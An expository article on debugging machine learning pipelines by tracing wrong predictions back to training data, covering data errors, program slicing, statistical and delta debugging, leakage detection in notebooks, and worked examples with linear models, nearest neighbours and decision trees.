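# Debugging machine learning pipelines by tracing failures back to training data

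## Machine learning pipelines and the errors their data can carry

To trace a machine learning failure back to training data, a developer starts from a wrong output, such as a photograph of a car classified as an animal, and looks for the training records that led the model to produce it. The idea comes from ordinary software debugging, in which a programmer works backward from a wrong value through the code that could have produced it. Machine learning programs contain relatively little code and a lot of data, as Chakarov, Nori and colleagues pointed out in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016), so developers have to look for faults in the data too. Before the data reaches the model, it is usually cleaned, joined and encoded. These steps are part of a pipeline that runs from the source data to training and prediction.

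### One record through a pipeline

In *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, Grafberger (2024) divides a pipeline into three stages: preprocessing, which combines and cleans tables; feature encoding, which turns rows into numbers; and training and scoring. *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, by Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, gives an example of such a pipeline, in which a data scientist wants to predict which patients are at risk of serious complications.

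An imaginary patient has one row in a table of demographic details and another in a table of clinical histories, and the script joins them on her social security number. If someone mistyped a digit in either table, the rows don't match and she drops out of the data without an error message.

The script then computes the average number of complications in each age group and labels a patient "yes" if her own count exceeds 1.2 times that average, and "no" otherwise. This label is the answer the model should learn to predict. Suppose the sixty patients in one age group average three complications, and one of them had four. The threshold is 3.6, so her label is "yes". If a clerk had typed 40 instead of 4 for someone else in the group, the average would rise to 3.6 and the threshold to 4.32. Her label would change to "no", although her own record is correct.

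Next the script drops columns it no longer needs, including age group, and keeps only patients from certain counties. It fills gaps in the smoker, county and race columns with each column's most common value. It then one-hot encodes these columns, giving each possible value its own column with a 1 where the value applies and a 0 elsewhere. It rescales income and number of children, and replaces each patient's last name with a list of numbers from a pretrained language tool. All these numbers are the patient's features, and together with the label they form a training example, one record the model learns from. After training, the same encoding turns a new patient's details into numbers, which the model uses to make a prediction.

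By this point, little in the row of numbers shows where it came from. Tracing its origin requires provenance, a record of which source records a derived record was made from. Grafberger and colleagues describe tracing encoded entries back to readable input by hand as tedious. Research on training data mostly skips this problem because, as Grafberger notes, it usually assumes a single clean dataset that is ready for encoding. Real pipelines can be much more complex. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter language model from scratch, for which six pipelines with more than thirty processing stages turned web pages, documents and code into 1,053 data subsets.

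### How examples become parameters

A linear classifier that uses just two of the patient's features, smoking (1 or 0) and rescaled income, is small enough to work through by hand. The label y is +1 for frequent complications and −1 otherwise. During training, the model learns one number, called a parameter, for each feature. This model, known as logistic regression, multiplies each feature by its parameter, adds the results to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability of frequent complications, 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

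Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is on an example, called the loss. Here the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label: close to zero when the model agrees with the label, large when it confidently disagrees. Gradient descent lowers the total loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small distance in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. In each step, every example contributes

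change in parameters = step size × y × (1 − p) × features.

When both parameters start at zero, the model gives a smoker with a rescaled income of −0.5 a 0.5 probability of frequent complications. Her label is +1, so training on her record alone with a step size of 1 moves the parameters to (0.5, −0.25) and raises that probability to 0.65. If her label were wrongly recorded as −1, the same step would move the parameters to (−0.5, 0.25) and lower the probability to 0.35.

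The factor (1 − p) matters for debugging because it means a few wrong labels can have a disproportionate effect on the model. Once the model gives probability 0.95 to the right answer for a patient like her, a correctly labelled copy of her record contributes with weight 0.05 and a mislabelled copy with weight 0.95. But all contributions go into the same two parameters, and the finished model contains no record of how each example changed them.

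Developers usually divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the validation set to choose settings such as the step size, and a held-back test set to estimate how the finished model will do on new cases. Schelter and Stoyanovich's *Taming Technical Bias in Machine Learning Pipelines* lists choosing settings on the test set among common mistakes, and says that even experts make such mistakes in highly cited studies. Stanford DAWN's *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0*, a checklist of data errors, notes that if a random split leaves records of one patient on both sides of it, the model can score well by memorising the patient.

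### Where the fault can lie

When a prediction looks wrong, the easiest thing to check is the test label. Real test sets contain some wrong labels, and in those cases the model may be right. The input record may also be faulty, for instance because one of several healthcare providers changed its data format. Chakarov and colleagues also list bugs in the learning algorithm's code, badly chosen features or settings, and errors in the training data as possible causes.

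Their method, like much of the work on tracing failures to data, assumes the code is correct. The reasoning is that users of a shared library find and fix its bugs over time, and that developers can choose settings by trying several and keeping the ones with the best validation score. There is no equally simple way to find errors in a large training set. *Debugging Large-Scale Data Science Pipelines* also attributes many pipeline errors to data and finds few tools for debugging it.

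This assumption seems fair for a standard library on a modest dataset, but not safe. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020) describes a case in which one type of classifier scored low only with a particular version of the library. The assumption looks even weaker for a large, custom-built training system. *No Second Run* lists five problems that its team diagnosed across the system, and only one concerned the content of the data (advertisements and low-quality pages left in the corpus). The other four were in settings and training code, including a data loader that changed the order of examples when training resumed on a different hardware layout.

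Errors in code and errors in data are also hard to separate. A practitioner in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) recalled noticing after a few months that a filter had excluded a quarter of the data. The filter was code, but it left the dataset with rows missing. In the running example of Chakarov and colleagues, a faulty collection script labels all five cars in the training set as animals. A method that ranks training examples can at best identify the five cars, and someone still has to find the script.

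### Kinds of data error

Some data errors can be found without a model. In *Navigating Data Errors in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Karlaš, Salimi and Schelter show a table of cancer patients in which one diagnosis reads "SKCX", a code that does not exist, and one entry reads "n/a". A dictionary lookup catches the invalid code, and a search for missing values catches the "n/a". A valid code for the wrong cancer passes both checks. For such errors, Karlaš and colleagues propose measuring how the value affects the model's quality.

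The damage done by wrong labels depends on how they arose. Random errors are scattered across the data, so similar examples with correct labels tend to outweigh them. Systematic errors affect a whole kind of example in the same way and push the model in one direction. Chakarov and colleagues simulated a systematic error by picking a word that occurs in a tenth of a set of film reviews and marking all those reviews as negative. The validation error of logistic regression rose from 0.14 to 0.24. Flipping a random tenth of the labels in two synthetic datasets raised it by only 0.02 in each. These results fit the explanation, but the datasets differ, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

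Joins and filters can damage a dataset even when every remaining row is accurate. For example, keeping only certain counties changes the mix of ages if the counties differ in age. Filling in missing values can also distort groups. Schelter and Stoyanovich imagine a form on which women leave the gender field blank more often than men do. If "male" is the most common recorded value, the usual default of filling blanks with the most common value records everyone who left the field blank as male. Missing groups are particularly difficult for methods that rank training examples, because these methods cannot rank the absent records that would have prevented the failure.

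Training data can also contain duplicates. Stanford DAWN's checklist gives the example of documents that all end in "All Rights Reserved", which leave a sentence classifier with one copy of that sentence per document. Duplicates make influential records harder to detect. Karlaš and colleagues note that if an influential record appears twice, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each appears to have no effect.

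After learning to predict text, language models are usually trained on preferences, where a person or another model marks the better of two answers, or on rewards, where a grader or a program scores each answer. Both kinds of label can be wrong. For example, a preference can mark the worse answer as better, or a faulty checker can give full marks to code that doesn't run. Such mistakes can be harder to recognise than a car labelled as an animal, since people may disagree about which answer is better.

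Sometimes a model's output repeats faulty training data almost word for word. In pilot runs for *No Second Run*, the prompt "deepseek" led the model to produce something resembling an access key, followed by the same block of configuration text over and over. A request for a dinner recommendation produced a multiple-choice quiz about whether a sentence made sense. A bare heading announcing a new example produced an endless run of near-identical division problems. AI agents wrote detectors for these patterns, ran them over all 1,053 data subsets and inspected the intermediate data stage by stage, while people set the priorities and approved the fixes. The investigation traced the problems to poorly cleaned configuration files, a weakly filtered collection of questions and answers, and a synthetic data generator whose prompts lacked variety. Searching for matching text worked because the model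 was reproducing its training data, but the same method would not work for a classifier that labels a car "animal", because that error leaves no text to search for.

### Three questions and the retraining test

Someone debugging a model needs to know what could have affected the result, what did affect it, and what to repair. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

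In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller argues that reasoning about code, for example by program slicing (picking out the statements that may affect a chosen value), determines what can happen in a run, but only an experiment can prove that something was a cause. He defines a cause counterfactually, as an event without which the effect would not have occurred. Taken literally, this definition makes the electricity supply a cause of every software failure, so Zeller looks for the smallest difference between the failing case and the closest case without the failure. For a trained model, a natural counterpart is the smallest change to the training data that makes the failure go away. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given model behaviour, in an attempt to find the examples behind a failure without trying every change.

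Finding the record that caused a failure doesn't settle whether to repair it because, as Zeller stresses, a cause need not be an error. An accurate but unusual patient record can produce a wrong prediction for a similar patient. Deleting the record might fix that prediction but make the data less representative of reality. Conversely, many wrong labels affect no prediction that anyone cares about. Karlaš and colleagues list three options for a faulty record: discarding it, which is easy but can lose useful data; repairing it, which often takes a lot of labour; and ignoring it, which takes no labour but may harm the model.

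The retraining test is the standard way to establish whether suspected training examples affected the result. The investigator removes or corrects those examples, trains again, and compares the outcome with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen examples. It makes sense to measure both the original failure and performance on separate data, since a change that fixes one failure may not fix related ones.

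The random removals serve as a control, because any deletion alters training. *LoRIF* (2026) includes an experiment that deletes between 128 and 58,146 of the 232,585 text blocks used to train a small language model. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a smaller dataset also means fewer parameter updates, so a comparison with the full dataset mixes the effects of losing those particular blocks and of training for less time. Deleting the same number of random blocks shortens training equally, so comparing the two deletions avoids this problem.

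Repeated runs are necessary because training involves chance. Zeller's rule for ordinary programs is that experiments must be repeatable, but training typically starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data generally give different models. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on hundreds of random halves of a dataset, 20 or 40 times per half, and compared the variance due to chance with the variance due to the choice of data. The variance due to chance was 3.43 times the variance due to data for a small image classifier, 0.19 times for a language model adapted to a question-answering task and 0.39 times for one adapted to Wikipedia text. The two language models started from fixed pretrained parameters, which probably explains some of why their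 ratios were lower.

A ratio of 3.43 means that chance accounts for about 77% of the variation in a single run's output. Averaging five runs, a common practice, divides the chance variance by five, to roughly 0.7 times the variance due to the data. These figures come from swapping half the dataset, and an investigator who removes a few dozen suspect examples will usually be looking for a much smaller effect. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that such noise is often larger than the influence of a single example.

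*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the result of training as a distribution over models. In practice, this could mean training many models and counting how many show the failure. If it appears in 18 of 20 models trained on the full data, in 17 of 20 trained after random examples are removed, and in 3 of 20 trained without the suspect examples, that is strong evidence that the suspect examples tend to produce the failure. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that attribution methods usually predict the average behaviour of newly trained models, which may differ from what the one model that failed would have done.

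Deleting suspect training examples and correcting them are different tests, and correcting them may remove a failure that deleting them leaves in place. If the only five cars in a classifier's training data are labelled as animals, deleting them leaves it with no examples of cars, while correcting their labels gives it five good ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares four treatments of the same 1,600 examples, selected from 64,000: deleting them, doubling their weight in the loss, rewriting their responses as refusals, or rewriting their responses as compliant answers. Because the selection stays the same, differences between the resulting models reflect the treatment, apart from chance.

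## How backward program slicing finds the code behind a wrong value

Backward program slicing starts from a wrong value and finds the program statements that could have affected it. In *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1981) described it as something experienced programmers do in their heads and showed how a tool could do it for them.

The programmer chooses a slicing criterion, which consists of a statement and a set of variables whose values look wrong just before that statement runs. The slicer then deletes statements that cannot affect those values, and what remains is the slice. Weiser requires the slice to be a working program that produces the same values for the chosen variables at the chosen point whenever the original program runs to the end.

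### A program of eight statements

This short program is adapted from one of Weiser's:

```
1  read X, Y
2  TOTAL = 0
3  SUM = 0
4  if X <= 1:
5      SUM = Y
   else:
6      read Z
7      TOTAL = X * Y
8  write TOTAL, SUM
```

Suppose a user enters 3 and 4, and the program writes a TOTAL of 12 when the right answer is 7. The slicing criterion is statement 8 and the variable TOTAL. The slice contains statements 1, 2, 4 and 7, which is half the program. Statements 3 and 5 affect only SUM, statement 6 reads a number that the program never uses, and statement 8 runs after TOTAL has its final value. The programmer checks the four statements in the slice and finds a multiplication sign in statement 7 where there should be a plus.

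A slicer finds the statements behind a wrong value by following two kinds of dependence. Statement B has a data dependence on statement A if A sets a variable that B uses and the program can get from A to B without overwriting that variable. B has a control dependence on a condition if the condition decides whether B runs.

*The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, 1987) defined control dependence precisely. Statement Y post-dominates statement X if every path from X to the end of the program goes through Y. Y is control dependent on X if Y does not post-dominate X, but there is a path from X to Y on which Y post-dominates every statement in between. In the example, statement 7 is control dependent on statement 4 because it runs only if the test fails. Statement 8 isn't, because it runs whether the test passes or fails.

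The program dependence graph has a node for each statement or condition and an edge for each dependence. Ferrante and colleagues designed it for compilers, which need to know which operations they can reorder or run in parallel. For the example program, it contains these edges:

| Statement | Data dependences | Control dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 (X) | none |
| 5 | 1 (Y) | 4 |
| 6 | none | 4 |
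| 7 | 1 (X and Y) | 4 |
| 8 | 2 and 7 (TOTAL), 3 and 5 (SUM) | none |

With this graph, slicing means finding everything reachable by walking backward. TOTAL at statement 8 can come from statement 2 or statement 7. Statement 2 uses only a constant, so the walk stops there. Statement 7 leads to statements 1 and 4, and statement 4 leads to statement 1 again. Ottenstein and Ottenstein (1984) pointed out in *The Program Dependence Graph in a Software Development Environment* that this takes time proportional to the amount of information in the slice. Weiser's own algorithm worked in rounds. It found the statements that affect the value directly, then the conditions that control them, then the statements that affect those conditions, and so on until it found nothing new.

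A backward slice can miss relevant statements if the dependence graph lacks edges. Ottenstein and Ottenstein give the example of a program that reads a value into a variable called "dummy" and never uses it. Weiser's slices omit this statement because no later value depends on the variable. But each read also advances the program's position in the input file, so an extra read changes the values that later reads return. Ottenstein and Ottenstein therefore treated the file as a variable, which keeps the statement in the slice.

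### How much a slice leaves out

If the graph contains every dependence, only statements in the slice can have caused the wrong value. Some of them may have had nothing to do with it. Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest possible slice, because that would require deciding whether two arbitrary pieces of code compute the same thing. Slicers that look only at dependences therefore keep some harmless statements, such as one that adds zero to X in a slice on X. An edge in the graph records that one statement can affect another, but not how much.

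To test whether programmers work this way, Weiser gave 21 experienced programmers three programs of 75 to 150 lines, each with one simple bug. They found 59 of the 63 bugs. He then showed them code fragments with the variables renamed and asked which fragments had been in the programs. They recognised the slice relevant to the bug in almost half the cases, about as often as blocks of neighbouring lines and much more often than other scattered statements. The relevant slice shared few lines with those blocks, so the programmers had probably pieced it together while debugging. However, this was an indirect test on small programs.

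Smaller slices are more useful, but slice size varies a lot. Weiser's first tool reduced a 380-line program to slices of 100 lines on average, and a 67-line program to 25. It removed almost nothing from a 15-line matrix multiplication routine, because nearly every statement affected the product. In a compiler of about 500 statements, every nontrivial slice contained the same 115 statements.

*Program Slicing* covered only a handful of programs. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) measured all the slices of 43 programs with up to 136,000 lines of code each. With the most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. Slices grew by 50% when the slicer didn't track calling context, which is the part of the program that called a function. Such a slicer can enter a date-formatting function from the billing code and leave it through the payroll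 code, adding payroll statements to a slice about bills.

Ruling out two thirds of a program is useful, but a third of 100,000 lines is still too much to read. *Thin slicing* (2007) argues that slices get this large mainly because the definition of relevance is too broad, and less because the analysis is imprecise. This seems right for the matrix routine, where the slice didn't help even though the edges were real.

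### Slicing a single run

Weiser's slices are static, meaning they cover every possible run of the program, but someone debugging usually has one failing run. Korel and Laski (1988) and Agrawal and Horgan (1990) developed dynamic slicing, which follows only the dependences that occurred in that run. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the graph has a separate node for each time a statement runs, so if a loop runs a hundred times, the slice can follow the one pass that produced the wrong value.

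In the example program, the dynamic slice for inputs 3 and 4 contains statements 1, 4 and 7. It excludes statement 2 because statement 7 overwrote the zero that statement 2 had assigned.

A dynamic slice can also be too small. Suppose the condition in statement 4 should have been X < 1, and the user enters 1 and 5. The program takes the wrong branch, skips statement 7, and writes a TOTAL of 0. That zero came from statement 2, which depends on nothing else, so the dynamic slice contains only statement 2 and leaves out the faulty condition. A relevant slice fixes this by adding conditions that could have changed the value if they had evaluated differently, along with whatever those conditions depend on. Here it contains statements 1, 2 and 4.

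Soremekun and colleagues approximated the relevant slice in their experiments by computing the static slice and keeping only the statements that had run. The resulting slice is easier to compute and at least as large as the relevant slice.

### Comparing runs and shrinking inputs

Statistical debugging runs the program on many tests, records which statements each run executes, and gives a high score to statements that run more often when the program fails. It doesn't follow dependences. Soremekun and colleagues illustrate it with a function that should return the middle of three numbers. The function passes five tests, but given 2, 1 and 3, it returns 1 because one statement assigns the wrong variable.

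Tarantula, a scoring formula from 2002, takes the share of failing tests that execute a statement and divides it by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that execute it. The faulty statement ran in the one failing test and in one of the five passing tests, so its score is 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83, the highest in the function. A statement that every test executes scores 0.5.

This method needs many passing runs that resemble the failing one, and a way to tell passes from failures. It also assumes that executing the faulty statement correlates with failing. If every run executes the faulty statement, it gets the same score as the harmless statements that every run executes.

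Soremekun and colleagues compared dynamic slicing with statistical debugging on 457 bugs in 46 C programs, counting how much code a programmer would examine before reaching the fault. For programs with a single fault, the average was 21% of the code (40 lines) with dynamic slicing and 26% (51 lines) with the best statistical formula. The statistical ranking put the fault first for 33% of bugs, but did badly on many others. Checking its top five statements and then switching to the slice worked best, at 15% of the code (30 lines). Statistical debugging did better than slicing on programs with several faults.

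These percentages probably overstate how well all the methods work. Many of the programs had fewer than thirty lines, and the measure assumes that a programmer recognises the fault on sight. The study also left out bugs that developers fixed only by adding code, because the faulty version contains no wrong statement to find.

The advice to stop after five statements fits how people use rankings. Soremekun and colleagues cite a survey in which three quarters of practitioners said they would look at no more than the top five. They also cite a user study by Parnin and Orso in which programmers tended to go back to following dependences when the top of the list didn't contain the fault. A ranking that places the fault fortieth may be of little use to programmers even if it is much better than chance.

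Delta debugging, which Zeller developed in 1999, shrinks an input that makes a program fail. It repeatedly removes parts of the input, reruns the program, and keeps any smaller version that still causes the failure. Suppose a program crashes on an eight-line file because of a conflict between lines 3 and 6. Neither half of the file causes the crash alone, so the algorithm tries removing quarters. The program still crashes without lines 1 and 2, so the algorithm removes them, then removes lines 7 and 8 for the same reason. It then tries single lines, and removes 4 and 5. The program needs both remaining lines to crash, so the search ends.

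The result is minimal in the sense that removing any one part makes the failure disappear, but it may not be the smallest failing input or the only one. The same procedure can reduce a long list of code changes to the few that broke a working program.

Delta debugging requires an automatic check for the failure and runs that are repeatable and take little compute, but it doesn't require knowledge of how the program works. A compiler crash usually meets these conditions. If the input were training data, every step would require training several models.

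### Recovering the code behind a notebook result

Dependence analysis is still useful for the code around a model. Much of that code is in notebooks, which are divided into blocks of code called cells that a data scientist can run in any order. A cell's results stay in memory even after someone edits or deletes the cell. For example, someone may run a cell that removes rows with unusually high incomes, delete the cell, and train a model on the filtered table. The notebook then no longer contains the code that removed the rows.

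*Managing Exploratory Messes in Computational Notebooks* (2019) presents tools that keep every version of a notebook's outputs and recover the code that produced a chosen one. Twelve professional analysts tried the tools and found them useful for cleaning up their notebooks. They also found new uses, such as writing documentation for themselves. *ChatDBG* (2024), a debugger built on a language model, has a slicing command for notebooks. In a four-cell example, slicing on a table of samples returns two cells, and slicing on the statistics computed later returns all four.

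In *Bolt-on, Compact, and Rapid Program Slicing for Notebooks*, Shankar, Macke and colleagues (2022) tested their slicer, nbslicer, on 374 real notebook sessions. Its backward slices were on average 66% smaller than those of a static slicer, without losing correctness. Its forward slices, which contain the cells that rerunning an earlier cell would affect, were 54% smaller. Shankar and colleagues note that static slicing of notebooks can miss relevant code as well as include unneeded code.

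If a tool treats a table as a single variable, a cell that reads the income column appears to depend on an earlier cell that changed only last names. *FlowBook* (2026) avoids this false dependency by tracking reads and writes for each column separately.

### Finding test data that leaks into training

Backward slicing can also check whether test data has influenced training, which makes a model look better than it is. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, demonstrate the problem with 200 rows of random numbers in 10,000 columns, and labels chosen at random. No model should do better than about 50% on new rows. But their script picks the 25 columns that best match the labels before it splits off the test set, and the model then scores 76%. With so many columns, some match the labels by luck, and because the script also used the test labels to pick columns,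 those matches hold in the test set too.

Yang and colleagues built a tool that finds such leaks by analyzing the code without running it. The tool follows data from variable to variable and distinguishes operations that treat each row separately from operations that combine rows, such as computing a mean. It reports preprocessing leakage if the training data includes information combined from rows that are also in the test data. In the patient pipeline, it would give this warning if the code filled gaps in the smoker column with the column's most common value before splitting the data.

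The tool also looks for test rows that appear in the training data (overlap leakage) and for models evaluated only on data used repeatedly (multi-test leakage). Multi-test leakage is a sign that developers may have used the test set to choose settings.

To measure accuracy, Yang and colleagues checked 100 notebooks by hand. The tool could process 94 of them and reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real. It missed 19 others, some because the code used libraries it didn't support. The hand labels needed correcting in seven notebooks, so people miss leaks as well. To keep its analysis simple, the tool makes some risky assumptions, such as that the two parts of a split don't overlap. If someone trained on the first 100 rows and tested on everything after row 50, it wouldn't detect the leak.

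The tool analyzed 107,603 notebooks from GitHub, taking about three seconds per notebook, and reported leakage in 29.6% of them. Multi-test leakage was the most common, at 18.5%, followed by preprocessing leakage at 12.3% and overlap leakage at 6.5%. Even among notebooks described as tutorials, 16.2% had at least one warning.

These figures count warnings and don't measure how far off the scores were. Yang and colleagues note that preprocessing leakage often has only a marginal effect when training and test data are similar. Some multi-test warnings may be mistaken, because a separate test set could exist outside the notebook.

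Dependence analysis works well for detecting leakage because test data shouldn't influence training at all, so any path between them is worth reporting. It is less useful for finding which training examples caused a misclassification, because all of them are supposed to influence the model. When Chakarov and colleagues trace the misclassified car backward, they find a path from every training example, so the search rules none of them out.

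## Why the slice of a prediction contains the whole training set

The misclassified car comes from an example by Chakarov and colleagues. Alice, an imaginary developer who isn't a machine learning expert, collects images of cats, dogs, elephants, trucks, cars and buses, and trains a logistic regression model to tell vehicles from animals. The model gets most test images right but misclassifies a small car because the faulty script labelled her five training cars as animals.

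Alice debugs this as she would any program, starting at the wrong answer and working backward. The answer depends on the score, and the score depends on every parameter. The parameters come from the last step of gradient descent, which adds up a contribution from every training example. Each contribution also depends on the parameters from the step before, which depend on every example too. She therefore traces the wrong answer back to all the training images and labels.

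If every training step uses the full training set, a dynamic slice of the training run also contains every example, because the program runs the line that adds an example's contribution for each example in every step.

Large models usually train on small batches, so a single step uses only a few examples, but a full pass over the data uses them all. However, if a copy of the model saved partway through the first pass already shows the failure, the examples it had not yet used cannot have caused it, unless preprocessing mixed their values into other rows.

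### Fifteen rows worked by hand

A smaller version of Alice's problem shows how much each label matters. Here each image has only two features:

| Images | Has wheels | Is small | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trucks | 1 | 0 | −1 (vehicle) |
| 5 cars | 1 | 1 | +1 (animal), which is wrong |
| 5 cats | 0 | 1 | +1 (animal) |

The model has a parameter a for wheels and a parameter b for smallness. An image's score is the sum of the parameters for the features it has. A score above 0 means animal, and a score below 0 means vehicle. Least squares, which is easier to solve by hand than logistic regression, finds the a and b that minimise the total squared difference between scores and labels. At that minimum, two equations hold:

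10a + 5b = sum of the labels of the ten images with wheels = 0

5a + 10b = sum of the labels of the ten small images = 10

The solution is a = −0.667 and b = 1.333. A new car has wheels and is small, so its score is a + b = 0.667, and the model classifies it as an animal.

Adding the two equations gives 15(a + b) on the left and the two sums of labels on the right, so the new car's score, a + b, is the total of both sums divided by 15. A truck's label appears only in the first sum and a cat's label only in the second, so each has a weight of 1/15 in the score. A car's label appears in both sums and has a weight of 2/15. No label has a weight of zero, so all fifteen are in the slice.

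Gradient descent reaches the same parameters in small steps, and the first two steps show how the dependences spread. In each step, every parameter changes by the step size times the sum of (label − score) over the images that have its feature. Suppose both parameters start at 0 and the step size is 0.05. In the first step, the labels of the trucks and cars cancel out, so a stays at 0, while b rises to 0.5. Cats have no wheels, so their labels have not affected a yet. In the second step, a falls to −0.125, which depends on the cats' labels because they helped set b, b changed the cars' scores, and those scores changed a. If the cats' labels had been −1, both parameters would still be 0 after two steps.

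### What Alice still doesn't know

The slice treats all fifteen labels alike, although a car's label counts for twice as much as a cat's.

The weights also show why she can't find the fault by changing one label at a time. Correcting one car's label lowers the new car's score from 0.667 to 0.4, which still means animal. Correcting two lowers it to 0.133, and it becomes negative, at −0.133, only after the third correction. In the story, Alice runs this kind of experiment on her real model. Changing any single label makes no difference, but changing a set that includes several cars has much more effect than changing other sets.

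Of the 455 ways to change three of the fifteen labels, only the 10 that relabel three cars make the score negative. Trying every set is impractical with 2,000 training examples, because there are more than 1.3 billion sets of three and each one requires training a model.

Even a successful search could stop too early. Correcting any three of the five wrong labels fixes the prediction for the new car, so a procedure that looks for the smallest sufficient change, as delta debugging does, would leave the other two in the data. Correcting all five gives a score of −0.667, a much safer margin.

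Changing correct labels can also move the score in the desired direction. Relabelling a cat as a vehicle lowers the new car's score by 0.133, half as much as correcting a car. If Alice corrected two cars and mislabelled two cats, the score would be −0.133, the same as if she had corrected three cars. An improvement after relabelling is therefore weak evidence that the old label was wrong, and someone has to look at the image to check.

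Deleting examples gives different results again. With m mislabelled cars left in the training set, the new car's score is 2m/(2m + 5). Removing one car lowers it only to 0.615. Removing all five lowers it to exactly 0, halfway between the two classes, so deleting these cars is never enough to make the model classify the new car as a vehicle.

For the cats, deleting and relabelling have opposite effects. Relabelling one cat lowers the new car's score to 0.533, but deleting the same cat raises it to 0.692. Deletion raises the score because the model gives cats a score of 1.333, above their label of 1, so each cat in the training set slightly lowers the scores of small images. An example's influence on a prediction is therefore defined only once we specify what would happen to the example instead.

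### Models that use only some of the labels

The dependence argument is weaker for models that make each prediction from a few training examples. The clearest case is a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the labels of the k training examples most similar to the new one. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) writes this as a weighted average in which the k nearest labels each have weight 1/k and the rest have weight zero.

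With k = 5, the new car's nearest neighbours are the five cars in the training set, since their features are identical to its own. Its score of 1 is computed from only those five cars' labels, all of which are wrong. These labels are the short list Alice wanted. To find the nearest neighbours, the program has to compare the new car with all fifteen training images, so a slicer that followed those comparisons would return every row. But the comparisons use only features, so someone looking for a wrong label can ignore the ten trucks and cats.

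Decision trees seem similar at first. A tree uses yes-or-no questions, called splits, about an example's features to sort it into an endpoint called a leaf. It then predicts the average or most common label of the training examples in that leaf. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) treats these examples as nearest neighbours selected by the tree. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Its predictions are also weighted sums of labels, and as *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (2023) notes, a training example that never shares a leaf with the new example has zero weight.

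However, the training algorithm also chooses the tree's splits, and it uses all the labels to do so. Suppose Alice trains a tree with a single split on the fifteen images. The algorithm tries both features and keeps the split with the smallest total squared difference between the labels and their leaf averages. Splitting on size gives a total of 0, because all the large images are labeled −1 and all the small ones +1. Splitting on wheels would put trucks and cars together and give a total of 10. The algorithm therefore splits on size, and the new car lands in a leaf with five cars and five cats. Each of those ten labels has a weight of 1/10, and the truck labels have a weight of zero.

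If Alice now corrects two cars, size is still the better split, with a total of 6.4 against 8.4. After a third correction the totals swap, and retraining produces a tree that splits on wheels. The new car then shares its leaf with the trucks instead of the cats, and its score jumps from 0.6 to −0.6. The table compares the new car's score under four models:

| Cars corrected | Least squares | Five nearest neighbours | Tree with the old split | Retrained tree |
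|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −0.40 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 5 | −0.67 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

Three corrections are enough to fix the failure. But if Alice looked only at the leaf in the old tree, she would conclude that even correcting all five cars could not fix it, because the five cats in the leaf would balance them out.

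*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) describes the same contrast in general terms. When the training data changes slightly, the leaf values change smoothly, while the tree's structure either stays the same or changes abruptly. Methods for trees usually assume a fixed structure, since they would otherwise have to consider every way the splits could change. That assumption is exactly right for two corrections in the table and badly wrong for three.

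Boosting trains trees one after another, each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. In the approximation that Chakarov and colleagues use for these models, a training label affects the prediction for a test image only if the labeled example shares a leaf with that image in at least one tree. They conclude that far fewer labels matter for boosted trees than for logistic regression, but this conclusion depends on the assumption that the splits and the scores from earlier trees stay fixed.

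Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* that dropping the second assumption alone spreads influence much further. Suppose a truck and a bus share a leaf in the first tree. The truck's label affects the bus's score, which changes the error that the second tree has to reduce for the bus. If the bus shares a leaf with the new car in the second tree, the truck's label affects the new car's prediction, even if the truck and the car never share a leaf. With hundreds of trees, such chains can connect a large part of the dataset. An existing method for tracking them took longer than retraining the model from scratch.

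Brophy and colleagues also let the tree structure change in experiments on 22 datasets with four widely used implementations of boosted trees. Removing one or very few examples often changed the structure slightly but significantly. Removing each example in turn and retraining identified the single most influential example for a prediction, as it must by definition, but it was poor at finding the most influential set of examples. Methods that assumed a fixed structure were better at finding such sets.

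A plausible reason is that removing one example can change a split in a way that removing it along with others would not. The fixed-structure assumption is false, but it can still be useful for ranking. Their own method, BoostIn, ignores both changed splits and chains between trees, yet it did at least as well as the method that tracks the chains and ran about 10,000 times faster.

The claim that a slice contains the whole training set applies fully to models such as logistic regression and neural networks, where all the examples adjust a shared set of parameters. For trees, it is true of training as a whole, although a prediction from a finished tree directly uses only the labels in one leaf. For nearest-neighbour models, it isn't true of the labels.

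### Slicing a neural network

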